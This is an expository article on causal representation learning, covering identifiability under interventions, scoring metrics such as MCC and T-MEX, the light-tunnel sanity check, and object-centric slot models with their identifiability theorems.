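Four experiments are enough for six variables, because there are six ways to choose two experiments out of four and each variable can be targeted in its own pair. Ten experiments are enough for 252 variables. The number of experiments required grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. Researchers could not use many fewer experiments even if they could measure every variable and knew every experiment's targets.

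Each experiment must hold the hidden variables it targets at a constant value, so that the data stop varying in some directions. The algorithm compares which directions disappear in each experiment to work out the targets and separate the variables. It also needs data from two noise settings, and the noise variance must change between them by a different ratio for each variable. Lee and colleagues suggest that the design suits experiments that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt several genes in each cell. However, such experiments would have to nearly switch off the hidden variables, and the measurements would have to be nearly linear in those variables.

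Lee and colleagues also prove guarantees for limited data. They know of only one other work with error bounds, and it covers interventions on single variables. That work's bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the guaranteed error requires 16 times as much data.

Measurement noise makes estimation even harder. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) estimates hidden variables from noisy data by pooling information across experiments. Its algorithm needs the causal graph and the intervention targets as input, so it could help a biologist who already knows the relevant pathway but not one who is looking for it. It also assumes that different hidden variables change the data in perpendicular directions.

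### Variables that always change together

Brehmer and colleagues assumed that an intervention could affect each hidden variable separately. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) kept the pairs of pictures but allowed interventions that affect only certain groups of variables. They asked how detailed a causal model the available interventions can identify. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) describe this approach as determining which hidden variables the data can't distinguish and representing them as a single higher-level variable.

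For an example with three variables, let the pictures of the valley show the rain R, the river level L and the muddiness of the water M. The true model is a chain:

L = R + D and M = L + V,

where V is mud from other sources, such as cattle. Only two interventions are possible. Cloud seeding changes the rain, and a sluice gate gives both the level and the muddiness new random values. Nobody can change the level or the muddiness alone.

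A program can recover the rain because it stays the same whenever the gate opens. But it can't separate the level from the muddiness. Define

S = L + M and T = L − M.

Substituting the equations above gives T = −V and S = 2R + 2D − T. A model with these variables has arrows from rain and T to S. Cloud seeding changes the rain without changing D or V, and the gate sets S and T together, so this model fits every pair of pictures as well as the chain does. Yet rain affects both L and M in the chain, while in this model it has no effect on T.

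The models share a coarser description, a graph with one arrow from rain to the state of the river. That state is a two-part variable, and each of the pairs (L, M) and (S, T) describes it completely. The pictures identify this graph and its two variables, but not the parts of the river's state or the arrows between those parts.

More interventions can split the block. If engineers install pumps that set only the level, the chain can represent this as a perfect intervention on L. The model with S and T can't, because S still depends on T after the pumps have set the level. If instead every intervention changed the rain, the level and the muddiness together, all three would belong to a single block containing the same information as the picture.

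We can compare variables by listing the interventions that affect each one. Only the gate affects the level and the muddiness, so we can't use interventions to distinguish them. An intervention can affect several variables and still help distinguish them. If one intervention changed rain and level and another changed level and muddiness, all three variables would have different lists. That would remove this obstacle, but Lee and colleagues' condition is stricter and also requires that no variable's list contain another's.

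The block is a macro-variable in a different sense from total cholesterol or temperature, which discard information by merging microstates. The state of the river combines two variables into one but keeps every combination of their values separate. A researcher who identifies the block learns where one causal unit ends and another begins, but doesn't get a simple summary such as "the river is dangerous".

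### Does it matter what happens inside a block?

Zaghw and colleagues prove that the ambiguity inside a block is harmless as long as people intervene on the whole block. They assume a correct high-level causal model in which each concept is a function of one block. If someone then re-describes the inside of each block in any reversible way, setting a block to the corresponding value still has the same effect in the high-level model.

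Mixing variables from different blocks can destroy this property. For example, if two switches each form their own block, a program might record the state of the second switch and whether the two switches differ. This record contains all the information about both switches, but turning the first switch off now means setting "differ" to "yes" if the second switch is on and to "no" if it is off. Setting one of the program's variables to a fixed value is therefore no longer a way to intervene on the first switch. Some mixtures preserve a particular high-level model, but Zaghw and colleagues show that any mixture across blocks fails to preserve at least one.

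They also tested whether an intervention could transfer from one trained network to another. They trained a reference network and ten others on simulated data with two blocks, then kept the reference and four of the others, which all reconstructed the data accurately. They translated changes to a concept into changes to a block in the reference network, and translated those into changes in the other four. The error relative to the correct result was at most .012, compared with about .008 for reconstruction alone. The test favoured the method because the networks had the same additive structure as the simulation, and the researchers used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts.

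When a concept doesn't depend on every detail of its block, several block values can produce the same concept value, just as different parts can add up to the same total. To set a concept, Zaghw and colleagues chose whichever of these block values was closest to the current one, but the high-level model does not determine this choice. Their theorem also takes the blocks as given. Saulus and colleagues address the separate problem of finding the blocks in systems with low-rank causal graphs.

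### What stays the same

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that many of these methods have the same basis. Researchers know that some part of the hidden information stays the same across certain data, and they train a program to find a representation with that property. The methods differ in what stays the same:

- Between two views of a scene, the exact values of the shared variables.
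- Between two experiments, the probability distribution of variables that the intervention doesn't affect.
- Between steps in a video, the rule by which unaffected variables change.

Suppose one camera in the valley records the rain and the river, while another records the river and a road. A program must produce the same numbers from both cameras' pictures, so the numbers cannot depend on the rain or the road, which each appear in only one view. The program must also keep as much information as possible, since otherwise it could output zero for every picture. Together, these requirements recover the state of the river as a block.

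Yao and colleagues also require that nothing outside the block share the property. In the pump experiment, the distribution of the rain stays the same, so a program could look for a variable whose distribution doesn't change. But if the engineers happened to choose levels with mean 0 and variance 2, as in ordinary conditions, the distribution of the level would stay the same too, and the program might return the level instead of the rain. Other theorems exclude such cases with assumptions like "sufficient variability" and "interventional discrepancy".

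Yao and colleagues show that 30 existing identifiability results follow from their framework. In their simulation, methods designed for interventions still worked when the changes were not valid interventions, as long as the right distribution stayed the same. This supports their main conclusion that hidden variables can be found without causal assumptions, although finding the arrows between them usually requires such assumptions. For example, the two cameras can identify the state of the river without providing evidence about whether rain affects it.

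This is useful because researchers often know that something stays the same even when they can't intervene on anything. But a method that relies only on this knowledge can recover the right variables without showing that they are causes. For example, a researcher can't learn what effects a variable has just from its presence in two photographs of the same scene.

### Who could perform the interventions?

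Biology comes closest to meeting the requirements, because researchers can disrupt thousands of genes and measure the results in individual cells. But Ng and colleagues point out that common techniques such as RNA interference are soft interventions. The hidden variables may also be groups of genes that work together. Disrupting one gene could then affect several groups, so intervening on a single gene would not amount to intervening on a single hidden variable.

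In general, it is hard to know that an experiment changed only one hidden variable before anyone has found those variables. A wet season brings more rain, but it also brings darker skies and greener grass, which change the pictures in ways unrelated to the river. Methods for unknown interventions don't require researchers to name the targets, but most still assume that each experiment has only one target.

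Robots and simulated worlds avoid some of these problems. A robot can repeat an action thousands of times and record each attempt, and a programmer can change one variable in a simulation while keeping everything else fixed. But a robot still can't separate variables that always change together when it acts.

In economies and societies, the available interventions are fewer and broader. A central bank can raise interest rates, but this may change borrowing, exchange rates and people's expectations all at once, and the bank can't rerun the same month with a different rate. Comparing countries and periods provides some variety, but Ng and colleagues' theorem requires the mixing function to stay the same across environments, and the same survey answer or price may reflect different things in different countries.

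Even data from controlled experiments may not meet the assumptions of identifiability theorems. Cadei and colleagues (2024) collected data from real ecology experiments to test whether methods could estimate treatment effects from high-dimensional observations. According to Yao and colleagues, Cadei's team noted that existing multi-view and interventional methods did not apply directly, even when several views and interventions were available, because the data did not fit the methods' assumptions.

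## What does it show when a method recovers the "true" variables?

In most tests of causal representation learning, researchers choose the hidden variables themselves. They write a program that turns these variables into pictures, run the method on the pictures and compare the variables it finds with the ones they chose. A high score shows that the method found the chosen variables, but other variables might describe the same pictures equally well.

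### How researchers score a method

The usual score for variables is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each hidden variable Zⱼ with a different learned variable Ẑ_π(j) and averages the sizes of the correlations, using whichever pairing π gives the highest average:

MCC = max_π (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(Zⱼ, Ẑ_π(j))|,

where d is the number of hidden variables. Suppose a method looks at pictures of the valley and returns two variables with these correlations:

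| | Learned variable 1 | Learned variable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | .2 | −.9 |
| River level | .8 | −.6 |

Pairing rain with variable 1 and the river level with variable 2 gives (.2 + .6)/2 = .4. The opposite pairing gives (.9 + .8)/2 = .85, so the MCC is .85.

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) scores a learned causal graph by counting the arrows that appear in either the learned graph or the true graph, but not both. If the true graph is rain → level → flooded area and the method returns rain → level ← flooded area, the distance is 2, because the reversed arrow counts as one missing arrow and one extra arrow.

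*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores can mislead when the hidden variables influence each other. Suppose two hidden variables have equal variance and a correlation of .9, and a method learns one variable equal to their sum and another equal to the first plus twice the second. Both learned variables are mixtures, but the MCC is .98. The paper also claims that a mixture can score exactly 1, although this would require perfectly correlated hidden variables.

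R², the share of one variable's variance that another predicts, has a similar problem. In the valley, the river level is the sum of rain and dam water, which vary equally, so a learned variable that depends only on the rain still predicts half of the variance in the level. If the dam water had a variance of .01 instead of 1, the same variable would predict 99% of it. A method can also get a perfect SHD with variables that are mixtures, so a good graph means little until someone has checked the variables.

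### A disc with two sets of coordinates

A low score can be misleading too. Suppose a programmer draws a disc at a random position in each picture. The disc's horizontal and vertical coordinates, x and y, are measured from the middle of the picture and are independent standard normal variables. A method returns the disc's distance from the middle and its angle, from −180 to 180 degrees. The distance and angle determine x and y, so the method has lost no information about the disc's position.

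However, the distance is uncorrelated with x and y, because a distant disc is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and at the top or the bottom. The angle is uncorrelated with x and has a correlation of about .69 with y. The MCC is therefore only about .35.

The programmer could have produced the same pictures by choosing a distance and an angle. The method would then have scored 1, and a method that returned x and y would have scored .35. The distance and angle are also independent of each other, so we can't use independence to choose between the two descriptions. If the pictures are the only evidence, the programmer's list is arbitrary, and the score measures agreement with that list.

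The choice isn't arbitrary if the disc is a load hanging from a crane, filmed from above. A gantry crane has one motor for each direction, so its operator can change x without changing y. A tower crane has one motor that swings the arm and another that moves the load along it, so its operator can change the angle and distance separately. A method that returned distance and angle for the gantry crane would have missed which variables the operator can change separately, even though it kept all the information in the pictures. A list of true variables is therefore a much better standard when researchers can point to controls that justify it.

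### The light tunnel

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a device with such controls. The light tunnel is a long chamber with a lamp, two polarising filters that can rotate, a camera and several sensors. It has five control inputs: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters. The filters scale the light that reaches the camera by a factor proportional to

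cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ is there because the filters never block all of the light. The overall brightness therefore depends on the difference between the angles, and the separate angles show up mainly in reflections around the edge of the picture. A network trained with the correct answers could read all five inputs from new pictures, so the information is present.

The researchers also built a simulated copy of the tunnel, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. They chose the input values and any causal relations between them, so the experiment tests the methods on a real process that turns causes into data, but not on naturally occurring causes.

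| Method and score | Ideal | Real data | Simulated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC | 1 | .285 | .891 |
| Contrastive, SHD | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Time series, average R² with the matching input | 1 | .092 | .120 |
| Time series, highest R² with another input | 0 | .620 | .636 |

The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, received 10,000 pictures taken under ordinary conditions and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each shifting the average of one input. It failed on the real pictures, where its five runs returned very different graphs. The researchers set it to return as many arrows as the true graph has, so each wrong arrow adds 2 to the distance between the returned graph and the true one. Every run on the simulated copy therefore had one wrong arrow, while runs on the real pictures had almost four on average.

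Gamella and colleagues blame noise, because the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the sensors add their own errors, while the method's code assumes that the same causes always produce the same picture. Their explanation is plausible, but the simulator may also leave out other details of the real pictures. Adding realistic noise to the simulated pictures would directly test whether noise is responsible.

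The multi-view method recovered the three colours from what the pictures share with sensors that respond only to the lamp. It did this even though different colour settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of the theory. The method should also have recovered the angle of one of the filters when it used the pictures and a sensor on that filter, but it didn't. In theory this was the easier problem, because the sensor reports the angle almost exactly. The part of the network that processed the sensor readings had learned the angle, but the part that processed the pictures had not.

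The time-series method, CITRIS, received a sequence of 100,000 measurements and the record of interventions it requires. The variables it learned hardly predicted the inputs they were supposed to match, on real or simulated data.

Gamella and colleagues conclude that the contrastive method fails because the real tunnel violates its assumptions about how causes produce data. They don't conclude this about the other two methods, which did about as badly on a simulated copy of the tunnel as on the real one. Those failures could also be due to the training procedure, the network design or too little data, although the researchers tried many settings, reproduced the original experiments and consulted the methods' developers. The results show that someone who downloads one of these methods and applies it to a simple device shouldn't expect it to work. They don't contradict the identifiability theorems,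 which assume unlimited data and perfect training.

The test also covers only one method from each family, and the researchers favoured methods with available code. They stress that success would be weaker evidence than failure, since a method that works on the tunnel might still fail on something more complicated.

It is unclear whether any method has since recovered the tunnel's five inputs. On a different system, *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) reports an MCC of at least .94 for three joints of a robot filmed by one camera. With two cameras and six joints, the method did less well on two of the joints. These results are encouraging, but the joint angles varied independently, so the method didn't have to separate variables that influence each other.

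Other researchers have built larger simulated tests. *CausalVerse* (2025) contains about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames, and lets users change the causal structure to suit a method's assumptions. MBZUAI, the university behind the benchmark, reports in *Causality meets reality* that networks trained with the correct answers scored almost perfectly on three of its scenes, which suggests that the networks are powerful enough for the task. Li and colleagues found that the benefit of causal constraints on this benchmark depended strongly on the training task used with them, such as reconstructing an image or filling in its missing parts. The theorems give little guidance on which task to choose.

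### Which actions count as interventions?

Even controls justify a list of variables only if people agree on what each control does. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue, adapted here to the valley. Sofia believes rain causes the river level. She asks Omar to set the level to 5, and predicts that the rainfall will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something, and finds that the level is 5 and the rainfall is always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on the rain as well, and asks him to try again. When he eventually gets the result she predicted, she says this confirms her theory.

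Someone who believed that the river level causes rain could argue the same way. Their model predicts that setting the level to 5 will raise the average rainfall to 2.5. If the rainfall stays the same, they could reply that Omar must have interfered with the rain.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish actions, which people perform in the world, from interventions, which are operations in a model. An interpretation specifies which actions count as which interventions. A model is valid under an interpretation if every action that counts as an intervention has the result the model predicts for that intervention. Sofia's interpretation is circular because an action counts as her intervention only if it has the result she predicted. If people interpret actions this way, every model that fits the passive data is valid and no experiment can refute it.

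They list four conditions that a good interpretation might be expected to meet:

- If an action has the same result as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- An action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
- An action that creates dependencies the causal graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

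Each condition sounds reasonable, but the paper proves that an interpretation that meets all four is circular for every action that changes the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as setting the river level to 5. It can't have created dependencies that the graph forbids, so some intervention in the model must have exactly the same result, though it may be a complicated one that changes several mechanisms. Because the results match, the action also counts as this complicated intervention. It still counts as setting the level, since adding an intervention to the list doesn't change that. But an action can't count as two interventions with different predictions, so the model must predict the same result for both. The action therefore counts as setting the level only if the model's prediction is correct.

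To make models testable, researchers have to give up at least one condition. One option is to count only perfect interventions. Suppose LDL and HDL cholesterol are independent and vary equally, and a heart disease score equals twice the LDL minus the HDL, plus noise. In passive data, each extra unit of total cholesterol goes with a score .5 higher. If a diet raises average LDL by 1 and leaves HDL alone, the total rises by 1 and the score by 2. The diet counts as an intervention on the total, so a model that predicts a rise of .5 is wrong. Under the circular interpretation, someone could defend this model by claiming that the diet had also changed how total cholesterol affects the heart.

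Another option is to count any action that gives a variable the required value as an intervention on that variable alone, but this can lead us to reject a correct model. If Omar ran the pumps and seeded the clouds on the same day, his action would count as setting the river level, and the extra rain would count as evidence against the true claim that the level doesn't affect the rain.

A less strict version counts only the simplest action that achieves the required value. In a study of smoking, volunteers who started smoking and also took up exercise wouldn't count, because there are simpler ways to start smoking. The definition of "simplest" has to come from outside the model, and it can determine whether the model is valid. Suppose the left side of a field has three places, with rewards of +1, −1 and +1, and a model predicts that going left earns +1 two times out of three. The model is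 correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three places at random, but wrong if it is to take the shortest walk, which leads to the middle place.

Jørgensen and colleagues also construct interpretations that drop the condition about other interventions or the one about new dependencies. They don't claim that causal models are untestable in practice. Experimental protocols and scientific conventions usually settle which actions count as interventions, and Omar could avoid the argument by agreeing with Sofia beforehand to run the pumps and do nothing else. Conventions help less with new kinds of variable. For example, no convention settles whether training a language model on people's ratings and training it on a written set of principles are the same intervention on its honesty.

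The paper defines a causal representation as one for which some model makes correct predictions, given an interpretation and a list of interventions. By this definition, no single set of learned variables is the causal one. If a disc's radius qualifies, so does its area. Even a variable that is always 0 qualifies, so researchers need other criteria to exclude useless representations.

Identifying the hidden variables isn't enough to guarantee correct predictions either. A method could learn x and y perfectly from data on a gantry crane that runs one motor at a time. But if someone counts a diagonal gust of wind as an intervention on x, the model will wrongly predict no change in y. The theorems depend on assumptions about the experiments in the training data, but validity also depends on which interventions might come later.

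### Learned variables as measuring instruments

Yao and colleagues suggest treating a learned variable as a measurement of one or more hidden variables, and judging it by whether it gives the right answer to a stated causal question. They call the measurement causally valid for that question if a calculation gives the same result with the learned variables as with the true ones.

The research question determines how exact the measurement must be. Suppose the position of a disc confounds the effect of a drug on reaction times, and a researcher wants to adjust for it. Distance and angle work as well as x and y, because either pair fixes the position. But to find out how far a drug makes people move the disc to the right, the researcher needs x itself, in known units. A variable that is correct up to an unknown change of scale is enough to adjust for confounding in many analyses, but not to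 estimate an average effect in centimetres.

They also propose a score, T-MEX. For each pair of learned and hidden variables, it tests whether the two are still related once all the other hidden variables are known. The score is the number of tests whose results conflict with what the learned variable is supposed to measure. A learned variable that records only the rain is correlated with the river level, but once the rainfall is known, the level gives no further information about that variable. It therefore passes this test, while R² would have made it look like a mixture of rain and river level.

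In one simulation, a network had to measure one hidden confounder and ignore two related variables. A well-trained network had a T-MEX of .12, close to the .1 expected from false alarms alone. When the researchers mixed the other two variables into its output, T-MEX rose to 2, although R² for the confounder was still .94. A poorly trained network had a T-MEX of 1.18 and an R² of .67. Across the three networks, the error in the estimated causal effect followed T-MEX but not R².

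They also used videos of ants from a randomised ecology experiment that tested whether exposure to a pathogen changes how much ants groom. A network can label these videos accurately and still give a biased estimate of the effect. Suppose ants groom in 20% of frames with or without exposure, and a network labels every unexposed frame correctly but mislabels 5% of exposed frames as grooming. If half the frames show exposed ants, the network is 97.5% accurate, but its labels would give an effect of 5 percentage points when there is none. The researchers trained 2,400 networks and compared those that were more than 80% accurate. The networks with a T-MEX of 0 gave significantly less biased estimates on average than those with a T-MEX of 1 (p = .0047).

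T-MEX needs measurements of the true variables to compare with the learned ones. It is therefore useful when people can label some of the data, as with grooming, but it can't check a variable that nobody has thought of.

### Testing without a list of true variables

Judging a representation by its use avoids arguments about the correct list of variables, but the result applies only to that use. A network that measures grooming well enough to estimate the effect of a pathogen might confuse grooming with fighting, which would matter to someone studying aggression.

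Predictions about new interventions are a broader test. If researchers write down the intervention and the learned model's prediction before the experiment, and the experiment isn't in the training data, a wrong model has a real chance of failing. *CIDER-FM* (2026) takes a related approach with the light-tunnel data. It uses a mixture of passive and experimental measurements to predict further measurements, without trying to recover the five inputs. But good predictions may not settle which variables are right. A model of the gantry crane in terms of distance and angle could predict every picture correctly by calculating how each motor changes both. The reason to prefer x and y is that each motor changes only one of them, and researchers can check this only if they know which motor was running.

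Checking whether independent learners agree is the easiest test, because it requires neither labels nor new experiments. If a theorem guarantees a unique answer, repeated runs should find the same variables up to order and scale. The five different graphs from the real light tunnel would have been a warning even to someone who didn't know the inputs. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, however, because learners with similar designs and data can make the same mistake. On the simulated tunnel, the contrastive method's scores barely changed from run to run, yet all five graphs had an arrow wrong.

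## When can objects be identified as separate units?

The identifiability theorems described so far assume a fixed list of hidden variables, such as the rainfall and the river level. Objects don't fit such a list, because their number can vary and they have no inherent order. One photograph of a street may show two cars and the next may show twelve.

Numbering cars from left to right creates false causal relations. Suppose two cars are 10 and 20 metres along a road, and the first moves to 30 metres. The ordered positions change from (10, 20) to (20, 30), so both variables change although only one car has moved. Researchers in object-centric learning therefore use slots, which are blocks of numbers that all have the same format. Each slot is meant to hold one object, and any slot can hold any object.

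### How a slot model works

Many current methods build on Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). It works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the image into a list of features, each describing a small region and its location.
2. The program fills every slot with random numbers from the same distribution, so that no slot specialises in one kind of object.
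3. The slots compete for features. For each feature, the program divides a total weight of 1 among the slots according to how well they match it. If the match scores are 2 for slot A and 0 for slot B, A gets .88 and B gets .12.
4. The program updates each slot using the weighted average of its features. It then repeats the competition and the update, three times in all in the original experiments.
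5. A decoder network draws a separate picture from each slot, with a mask that sets the slot's share of every pixel. The shares add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the pictures is the reconstruction.

Slot Attention is trained to reconstruct images, without object labels. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-drawn scenes with up to six simple solids, it scored 98.8% on the adjusted Rand index, excluding the background. This index measures how well two groupings of pixels agree, with 100% for a perfect match and about 0% for chance.

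Later models keep the competition between slots but change the encoder or decoder. *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (2026) uses DINO, an existing vision network, as the encoder, and its decoder reconstructs DINO's features instead of pixels. *MUFASA* (2026) uses a decoder that reconstructs the image patch by patch, with each patch depending on the earlier ones.

Accurate reconstruction alone doesn't explain why a slot would hold an object, because a program could reconstruct every image perfectly by storing the left half in one slot and the right half in another.

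### One object per pixel

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023), Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues gave what they believe is the first proof that slots can recover objects without supervision. They write an image as x = f(z₁, …, z_K), where z_k contains the hidden numbers that describe object k's properties. Their two assumptions concern the Jacobian of f, a table of how fast each pixel changes as each hidden number changes.

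The first condition, compositionality, is that each pixel responds to at most one object. If Iₖ(z) is the set of pixels with a nonzero derivative with respect to object k, then Iⱼ(z) and Iₖ(z) do not overlap when j ≠ k. These sets can differ from image to image, so objects can move.

The other assumption, irreducibility, is that no object splits into independent parts. For every way of dividing an object's pixels into two groups S and S′,

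rank J(S ∪ S′) < rank J(S) + rank J(S′),

where J(S) contains the rows of the Jacobian for the pixels in S. The rank is the number of separate hidden quantities needed to account for small changes in those pixels. The left side can never exceed the right, so, as *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) points out, irreducibility only rules out equality.

For example, take images of a disc and a square that stay in place and vary only in brightness:

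| Pixels | Change with disc's brightness | Change with square's brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Left half of disc | 1 | 0 |
| Right half of disc | 1 | 0 |
| Left half of square | 0 | 1 |
| Right half of square | 0 | 1 |

Each half of the disc has rank 1, and so does the whole disc. Since 1 is less than 1 + 1, the disc doesn't split. The disc and the square together have rank 2, which equals 1 + 1, so they are separate objects.

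Suppose a program has two slots with room for one number each. If one slot draws the left halves of both shapes and the other draws the right halves, each slot has to hold both brightnesses, which takes four numbers in total. If the slots hold the sum and the difference of the brightnesses, two numbers are enough, but every pixel depends on both slots. To reconstruct the images with each pixel depending on only one slot, the program has to give each shape its own slot.

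The theorem generalises this argument. Suppose f is smooth and invertible and meets both assumptions. If the learned encoder is also smooth and invertible, and the learned decoder is compositional, then each learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one object's properties. Those properties may still be mixed within the slot, just as variables may be mixed within the blocks that interventions identify.

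The objects don't have to be statistically independent. This matters because a picture with a coffee cup in it is more likely to also contain a table, even though the two are separate objects. The impossibility results for passive data don't apply here because the theorem restricts how hidden variables produce pixels.

To measure violations of compositionality, Brady and colleagues use the compositional contrast,

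C = Σₙ Σ_{j<k} ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖ ‖∂fₙ/∂zₖ‖,

where n runs over the pixels. It is zero only if every pixel depends on at most one slot. In tests with 180 networks on artificial data, those with both low reconstruction error and low contrast recovered the true slots. Slot Attention and two other models showed a similar trend on simple images, although their slots also held some information about other objects. These models had more room in their slots than the theorem allows. With spare room, a program could store both brightnesses in each slot.

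### Shadows, reflections and hidden objects

Most photographs violate compositionality. Brady and colleagues mention reflections, translucent objects and the borders where one object hides another. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, allow several objects to affect a pixel as long as their contributions add up:

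f(z) = f₁(z₁) + … + f_K(z_K).

The light from two spotlights on a wall adds, so a pixel that gets .3 from one and .4 from the other has a brightness of .7. If each object's contribution to the image is sufficiently nonlinear and some weaker conditions hold, a model with an additive decoder that achieves perfect reconstruction recovers the objects. The decoder can also draw new combinations of them. In one example, two balls move up and down but are never both high in the training images. The decoder learns to draw each ball high, so it can draw both high together.

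Additivity doesn't cover ordinary occlusion. If a white ball of brightness 1 hides a grey ball of brightness .5, the pixel has brightness 1, not 1.5. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that the masks in models like Slot Attention aren't additive either, because each slot's share of a pixel depends on the other slots.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, treat both theorems as cases of one principle, that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. They measure complexity by a number n:

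- If n = 0, no pixel responds to two objects.
- If n = 1, a pixel can respond to two objects, but their contributions add.
- If n = 2, the formula for a pixel can also contain products of two hidden numbers from different objects.

An object also must not split into parts whose interactions are this simple. They prove that, under further technical conditions, the objects are identifiable for n = 0, 1 and 2, and conjecture that the same proof strategy works for higher n.

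With n = 2, the extension allows a shadow to vary in darkness but excludes an ordinary moving shadow. Suppose a spot on a table has brightness t(1 − s), where t is the paleness of the table and s is the darkness of a cup's shadow. The mixed derivative with respect to t and s is −1, so the contributions don't add, but every third derivative is zero, so the case fits n = 2. If the shadow moves, s depends on the cup's position p. The derivative taken once with respect to t and twice with respect to p is then −s″(p), which is not zero as the soft edge of the shadow crosses the spot, so the case no longer fits.

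| Assumption | Occlusion | Shadow | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object per pixel | Fails at the border | Fails where the shadow falls | Fails where the reflection appears |
| Contributions add | Fails, as the front object replaces the other | Fails, as a shadow multiplies the light | Holds if the mirror's position and shininess are fixed |
| Products also allowed | Fails at moving borders | Holds if only the darkness varies | Holds if only the shininess and the reflected colour vary |

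In practice, a method may tolerate some violations of its assumptions. Brady and colleagues trained a general-purpose network with penalties, including one on pixels that depended on more than one slot. On simple shapes without reflections, the network scored 95% on a measure of how strictly each pixel depended on one slot, while a similar network trained without the penalties scored 57%. On CLEVR6, where objects reflect each other, it scored 84%, while Slot Attention with a decoder that rendered each slot separately scored 95%. But the separate decoder failed to render the reflections, so its higher score is partly due to an error.

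*Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) restricts the distribution of the slots instead of requiring an additive decoder. It models the slots across all images as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, and proves that this identifies the slots up to their order and an affine transformation, which can rescale, shift and linearly mix a slot's contents. The method also avoids computing the compositional contrast, which would take at least 125 gigabytes of graphics memory for one fairly small network. However, the true slots are hidden, so nobody can check directly whether they form such clusters.

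Two results address narrower questions. *LinSlot* (2026) proves that attributes within a slot, such as colour and shape, are identifiable if the slots are already fixed and certain other conditions hold. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) considers hidden variables that affect overlapping groups of measurements. For example, a lamp might affect the pixels of both a cup and a table. The paper guarantees that variables affecting both groups are kept separate from those affecting only one, so a model couldn't mix the lamp with the colour of the cup.

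An object that is completely hidden cannot be recovered from a single image, whatever we assume about how objects combine. The theorems about decoders also require the image to determine the contents of every slot, in order, but if two slots with the same format swap contents, the image stays the same. Brady and colleagues expect that they can adapt their theorem to this ambiguity. It doesn't matter for describing a scene, but it does for keeping track of which object is which.

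### Have segmentation models made slots unnecessary?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that large segmentation models, which outline the objects in an image, have largely achieved the goal of slot models. They compared the two on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, which contain computer-generated scenes of scanned real objects. Each scene has 3 to 10 objects in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E. The Rand index here covers only object pixels. Overlap measures how closely the best predicted outline fits each object.

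| Model | MOVi-C Rand index | MOVi-C overlap | MOVi-E Rand index | MOVi-E overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion (slots) | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| Dinosaur (slots) | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned Dinosaur (slots) | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES (segmentation) | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM (segmentation) | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models scored much higher without training on these datasets, and HQES had trained on only about 151,000 images. The gap in overlap is especially large in the crowded scenes of MOVi-E. These scenes are synthetic, so scores on ordinary photographs could differ.

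Rubinstein and colleagues then used the outlines to classify objects against misleading backgrounds. On one such test, a classifier was right 78.5% of the time with outlines from HQES and 71.5% with outlines from a slot model. They claim only that these results show the approach's potential, because choosing the relevant outline among many is still difficult.

The case for using segmentation models to outline objects is strong. But HQES learned from images in which people had marked the objects, so its success doesn't show that a program can discover objects from unlabelled data. An outline also isn't a causal variable, because it shows which pixels belong to a car but not the car's speed or what would happen if someone braked. Slot models haven't clearly been shown to capture this causal information either. Rubinstein and colleagues report a consistent lack of evidence that object-centric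 methods help to identify causal mechanisms.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, lists two further limits of slot models. They assume that the environment divides cleanly into separate objects, and the computation needed to model interactions between every pair grows with the square of the number of objects. Twelve cars form 66 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950.

### Wheels, cars and traffic

A correct theorem about units may still find units that people wouldn't count. In Brady and colleagues' 2023 theory, an object's parts belong together because they share hidden information, so the units depend on what varies in the data:

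| Data | What varies | Units |
|---|---|---|
| A car driving past | Position, which also fixes how far the wheels have turned | The car |
| Cars of different colours on a garage lift with the engine running | Paint colour and wheel angle | The body, and all the turning wheels together |
| A convoy with fixed spacing | Position of the convoy | The convoy |

When the car drives past, the body, the wheels and the whole car all have rank 1, so the car is a single unit. When it is on the lift, the body and the wheels each have rank 1 but the whole car has rank 2, so the body and the wheels are separate units. The turning wheels form one unit even though they don't touch, because the same angle accounts for changes in all of them. People looking at the same pictures would count each wheel separately.

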